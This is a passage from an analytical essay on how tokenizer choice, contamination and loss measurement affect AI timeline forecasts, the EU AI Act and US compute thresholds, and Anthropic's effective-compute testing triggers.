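tokens. For Chinchilla, with s = 50, that is about 350 tokens. To hold out for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.0088 nats.

This target of 0.0088 nats is much smaller than the uncertainty about E. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law, E changed by 0.12 nats, about 14 times the target. The refit also makes the curve steeper. Reaching the target would take about 7 × 10³² FLOP with the original constants and about 6 × 10³⁰ with the refit, more than 100 times less.

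The unit of length matters too. An earlier post, *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, gives the length of a paper as 3,000 to 10,000 words, but Barnett and Besiroglu count tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, mistaking one unit for the other would change the required compute more than fivefold. A forecaster who fixes the amount of text and converts the whole scaling law can use any tokenizer, because the evidence per token and the number of tokens change in opposite directions.

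Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the judge. Barnett and Besiroglu estimate that s is between about 10 and 290, with a 15% chance that it is lower and a 15% chance that it is higher. With the original constants, the compute estimate at one end of that range is about three billion times the estimate at the other. Barnett and Besiroglu describe their results as highly preliminary and their method as untested, and they propose measuring s by having volunteers judge texts revealed one word at a time. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turns the calculation into dates, carries a warning that its output does not represent its authors' overall views.

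### What current timelines rest on

Forecasts in 2026 mostly start from what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's original model is based on time horizons from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their research.

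None of these measurements involves loss or a tokenizer. Loss enters indirectly, because the original model uses the time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Forecasters need a rate of algorithmic progress to express progress in effective compute, and they have often used Ho and colleagues' threefold a year. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland puts the usual estimates at 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, with either perplexity or certain exam scores held fixed, and raises the overall figure to 6.3-fold.

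Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the figure Lifland uses. With a halving time of 7.5 months for algorithms, the milestone is 2.6 years away. With a halving time of 10 months, the value after the largest plausible correction for tokenizers, it is 3.0 years away. Even this difference disappears if the forecaster derived the 1,000 from past progress using the same halving time, because an error in the rate then changes the requirement and the speed of progress toward it by the same proportion.

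The error no longer cancels if training compute stops growing, for example because of a treaty or a chip shortage. Algorithms would then have to supply the whole 1,000-fold gain, which would take 6.2 years at the faster rate and 8.3 years at the slower one. It would take even longer if much of the measured progress depends on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

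## Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Regulators and AI companies use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Laws set their thresholds in FLOP, which a developer can count without measuring loss. Some company policies have instead used effective compute, which a company has to infer from a model's performance. The choice of tokenizer changes how many FLOP a developer spends on a given text, and switching tokenizers can make an estimate of effective compute wrong.

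### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the lowest of the main thresholds. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, official text as of July 27, 2026). The Act treats such a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

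The European Commission's guidelines (2025) add a lower threshold, under which a model is generally considered general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission would start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on that date.

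Two US states set compute thresholds ten times higher than the EU's main threshold. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also uses 10²⁶. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had already used the same number.

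### How the Commission counts FLOP

Under the guidelines, a provider must estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the number to two significant figures and explaining the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must track its actual compute use throughout the model's life.

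The European Commission describes two methods for estimating training compute. One multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The other method multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Repeated tokens count each time, so a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times had about 10 trillion training tokens.

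Providers also have to decide which computation to include. As a general rule, they count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counts toward the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
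| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training |
| | Research experiments that only teach the developers something |

Providers may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

### One model, three tokenizers

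Only the second method uses the number of tokens. Take a model with 200 billion parameters whose developer wants to train it on 40 trillion bytes of English text. With the token lengths measured in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, the formula gives these totals:

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Training tokens | Training compute, in FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 1 | 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | yes |
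| Byte-pair encoding (BPE) | 4.57 | 8.75 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 6.49 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | no |

All three versions in the table have the same number of parameters and are trained on the same text, but the EU would presume systemic risk only for the two whose tokenizers average fewer than 4.8 bytes per token. None of the three would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American laws.

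The SuperBPE total is 26% below the BPE total, a difference slightly smaller than the error the Commission accepts. If a provider estimated 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then used 1.01 × 10²⁵, its estimate would be acceptable, but it would have to notify the Commission.

The choice of tokenizer can also move a model across the lower threshold. One of the models in the guidelines has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which works out to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If its tokens had been 35% longer, which is the difference between BPE and SuperBPE here, training on the same text would have taken 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold.

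### Whether a longer token is a loophole

The SuperBPE developer did use less compute. At half of peak speed, the BPE version would take about 5.9 million H100-hours and the SuperBPE version about 4.4 million, and an inspector could confirm the difference from the cloud provider's records. So if the law is meant to measure compute, it does so correctly in this case.

But legislators chose compute as a stand-in for capability, and the threshold would treat the SuperBPE and BPE models differently even if they were equally capable. In the experiments described earlier, the two tokenizers gave similar losses at equal compute. Here the SuperBPE model would use 26% less compute, so it would probably be close to the BPE model in capability, with slightly higher loss. The largest budget in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* was 5,000 times smaller than the EU threshold, though, so these results can't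 reliably show the exact difference.

Even if SuperBPE saved the full 26% of compute without reducing capability, the saving would be small by the field's standards. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss by as much in a little over three months, at Ho and colleagues' rate of threefold a year.

A mistake about the model's design could cause a much larger error. The European Commission recommends the formula only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Llama 4 Scout uses less than a sixth of its parameters for each token, so entering its total parameter count would overstate its compute more than sixfold. Similarly, if a model groups bytes into longer latent tokens, counting every byte as a token would greatly overstate the compute used by the main part of the network. The hardware method avoids both problems.

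### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter. They reason that more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They concede that none of these correlations is strong, which makes compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Their case for using it depends on its practical advantages.

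A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, so a regulator can require precautions, such as protection against theft, during training. Compute is also easy to calculate, and cloud providers can confirm it without seeing the model or its data. Training cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level would exempt most universities and small companies. Developers can't easily evade a threshold, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

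They compare compute with other measures and rate loss as a somewhat better guide to risk, but nobody can measure a model's loss before training it. The scoring problems from earlier sections are another reason to prefer compute, since a regulator who used loss would also have to specify the text, the unit, the context length and a check for contamination.

Because compute is a crude measure of risk, Heim and Koessler would use it only to decide which models to examine. Tests of each model would then determine which safety measures it needs. They point to similar filters in other areas of law. In the EU, for example, online platforms have to assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users, whether or not anyone has shown that they cause harm.

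The EU AI Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that researchers fitted scaling laws to pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and that recounting after every modification would be a burden. The second argument is weaker now because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, which a pretraining-only rule would miss.

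### The case against them

The AI researcher Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. As Heim and Koessler summarize it, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler respond that she pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. An imperfect filter can still be useful if it only prompts a closer look, and regulators can change the threshold.

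That answer addresses her first point better than her second. A filter has to let through the models that don't matter and catch those that do, and a fixed threshold stops doing this as the technology changes. Suppose algorithms have improved threefold a year since August 2024. By December 2026, a developer could use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to match the loss that took 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to fall to that figure.

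The Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. A threshold that had grown at that rate since August 2024 would now be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times the figure for a fixed level of capability. The difference between two tokenizers hardly matters next to that gap. The larger disagreement is about whether the law should cover all models above some level of danger or only those at the frontier.

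Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms make a model with a given amount of compute more dangerous, but they also bring smaller companies within reach of the threshold and so increase the cost of oversight. If models just above the threshold turn out to pose little risk, regulators should raise it. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far.

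Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months and the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the official text still set it at 10²⁵ FLOP in late July.

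A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. This gives some protection to a developer whose methods were wasteful, such as one that trained on single bytes. It does not address a very efficient model below the threshold, although the Commission can designate such a model itself.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

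Effective compute is meant to account for changing methods. A company estimates how much compute an older, fixed method would have needed to match a new model's performance, so the measure reflects both better algorithms and more chips.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, the company would compare each model's effective compute with that of the last model it had fully tested for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. It would run the full tests again if the new model's effective compute was at least four times as high, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The executive responsible for the policy could also order the tests at any time.

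Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to the dangers, such as code and science. It called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace the metric. Loss is the natural measure of performance during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions, though the policy didn't name it.

Other companies had similar triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase.

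How a company defines effective compute can decide whether it runs the tests. One definition multiplies the FLOP by an efficiency factor for better algorithms. Another asks how much compute an efficiently trained baseline would have needed for the same performance. The two differ when a developer trains a small model for an unusually long time to make it cheaper to run. Here are three models that use the same methods, with losses from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla scaling law:

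| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 23 billion | 210 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 12.6 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Training compute, relative to the first | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Reducible loss, in nats per token | 0.156 | 0.152 | 0.105 |
| Effective compute judged by loss, relative to the first | 1 | 1.1 | 9 |

Suppose the company fully tested the second model because six months had passed. The third model is only three times larger when judged by FLOP, so it needs no new tests, but it is about eight times ahead when judged by loss. Anthropic's wording, which refers to "performance improvement", fits the definition based on loss.

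### How small a fourfold change is

With the exponent of 0.15 from the Chinchilla law, a fourfold increase in compute multiplies reducible loss by 4^−0.15, or 0.81, which is a fall of about 19%. As a share of total loss, the change is much smaller:

| Trigger | Fall in reducible loss | Fall in total loss, starting from Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 10% | 1.3% |
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 19% | 2.4% |
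| 6-fold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 24% | 3.0% |

The percentages in the last column shrink as models improve, because a smaller share of their loss is reducible. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the original constants imply that a fourfold increase would lower total loss by only about 1%.

A change of tokenizer could therefore hide the whole improvement or greatly exaggerate it. Suppose the last fully tested model has Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats per token, and its successor has four times the effective compute. With the same tokenizer, the successor's loss would be 1.89. If its new tokenizer split the test text into 3.5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would be 1.96, and the better model would look worse. With 3.5% more tokens, the loss would be 1.83, and the formula would give an increase in effective compute of about 50-fold. The first error is the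 dangerous one because it would lead the company to skip tests it had promised to run.

A company can easily prevent this when comparing its own models by scoring both in bits per byte on the same text. But companies do change tokenizers between models, which can change the token count by far more than 3.5%, as it did with Claude Opus 4.7.

Contamination is harder to remove. With the figures used earlier for memorized and unseen text, memorizing about 2.6% of the test bytes would lower total loss by 2.4%, as much as a fourfold increase in compute does for a model like Chinchilla. If only the new model has memorized them, the company runs its tests too early, which wastes effort but is safe. If only the old model has memorized them, the new model's progress is understated and the tests come late. Anthropic planned to use public code and scientific papers, two kinds of text that are especially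 likely to be in training data.

The result also depends on how the company weights the datasets. Suppose a model's progress is equivalent to a sixfold increase on code and a twofold increase on science. If the company averages the two on a logarithmic scale with equal weights, the result is 3.5-fold, just below the trigger. If it gives code twice the weight of science, the result is 4.2-fold and the model needs full testing. Neither set of weights is wrong, so a company should choose the weights before it sees the results.

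These examples are hypothetical. Anthropic (2026) publishes a history of its policy that lists four ways the company fell short in the first year. For example, one set of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. None of the four involved a tokenizer or contaminated text.

The six-month rule also limited the damage an error could do. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and takes a little under seven months to grow fourfold. On average, then, the six-month rule would have required new tests at about the same time as the loss-based threshold.

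A second rule in version 2.2 left less room for error. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide immediately, the company promised not to train another with "comparable or greater capabilities" until the security was in place. A footnote defined that phrase as 1x or more in effective compute. Anthropic would have had to judge during pretraining whether the new model had reached the earlier one's effective compute, and near that threshold a small error in loss could lead it to pause too late or unnecessarily.

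Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but had not reached the fourfold trigger. Better post-training could explain much of that jump. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which is more than the trigger. Anthropic used calendar time to account for these improvements because it had no metric for them.

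Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising for use inside companies but advise regulators against it for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's development to apply it. Outsiders would also need access to the model to check its effective compute, whereas they can check FLOP from hardware records. Heim and Koessler add that if the chosen measure is loss, effective compute is no better a guide to risk than ordinary training compute, though it may appear to be.

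### What version 3 put in its place

Anthropic had already made its rules less numerical in October 2024. The first version of its policy required a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It removed the requirement because researchers could not yet confidently predict how large the buffer should be. The same revision extended the interval between full tests from three months to six.

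Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) mentions the fourfold trigger only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has analyzed. If an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

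The choice of tokenizer can't move a model past a trigger that has no numerical threshold, but such a trigger also gives outsiders less to check. Under version 2.2, someone with the loss data could have calculated whether a model was above or below the fourfold threshold, whereas "significantly more capable" depends on the company's judgment. The fixed schedule for Risk Reports partly makes up for this, because the reports are due whether or not anyone notices an improvement.

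One part of the policy still uses a measure much like effective compute. Anthropic recommends much stronger protections once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and one sign of this would be capabilities improving at twice their earlier rate. In a footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold scaleup in a year. To apply this test, Anthropic has to measure progress across several generations of models, whose tokenizers and training data may differ. By July 2026 it had revised the definition twice, and it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".
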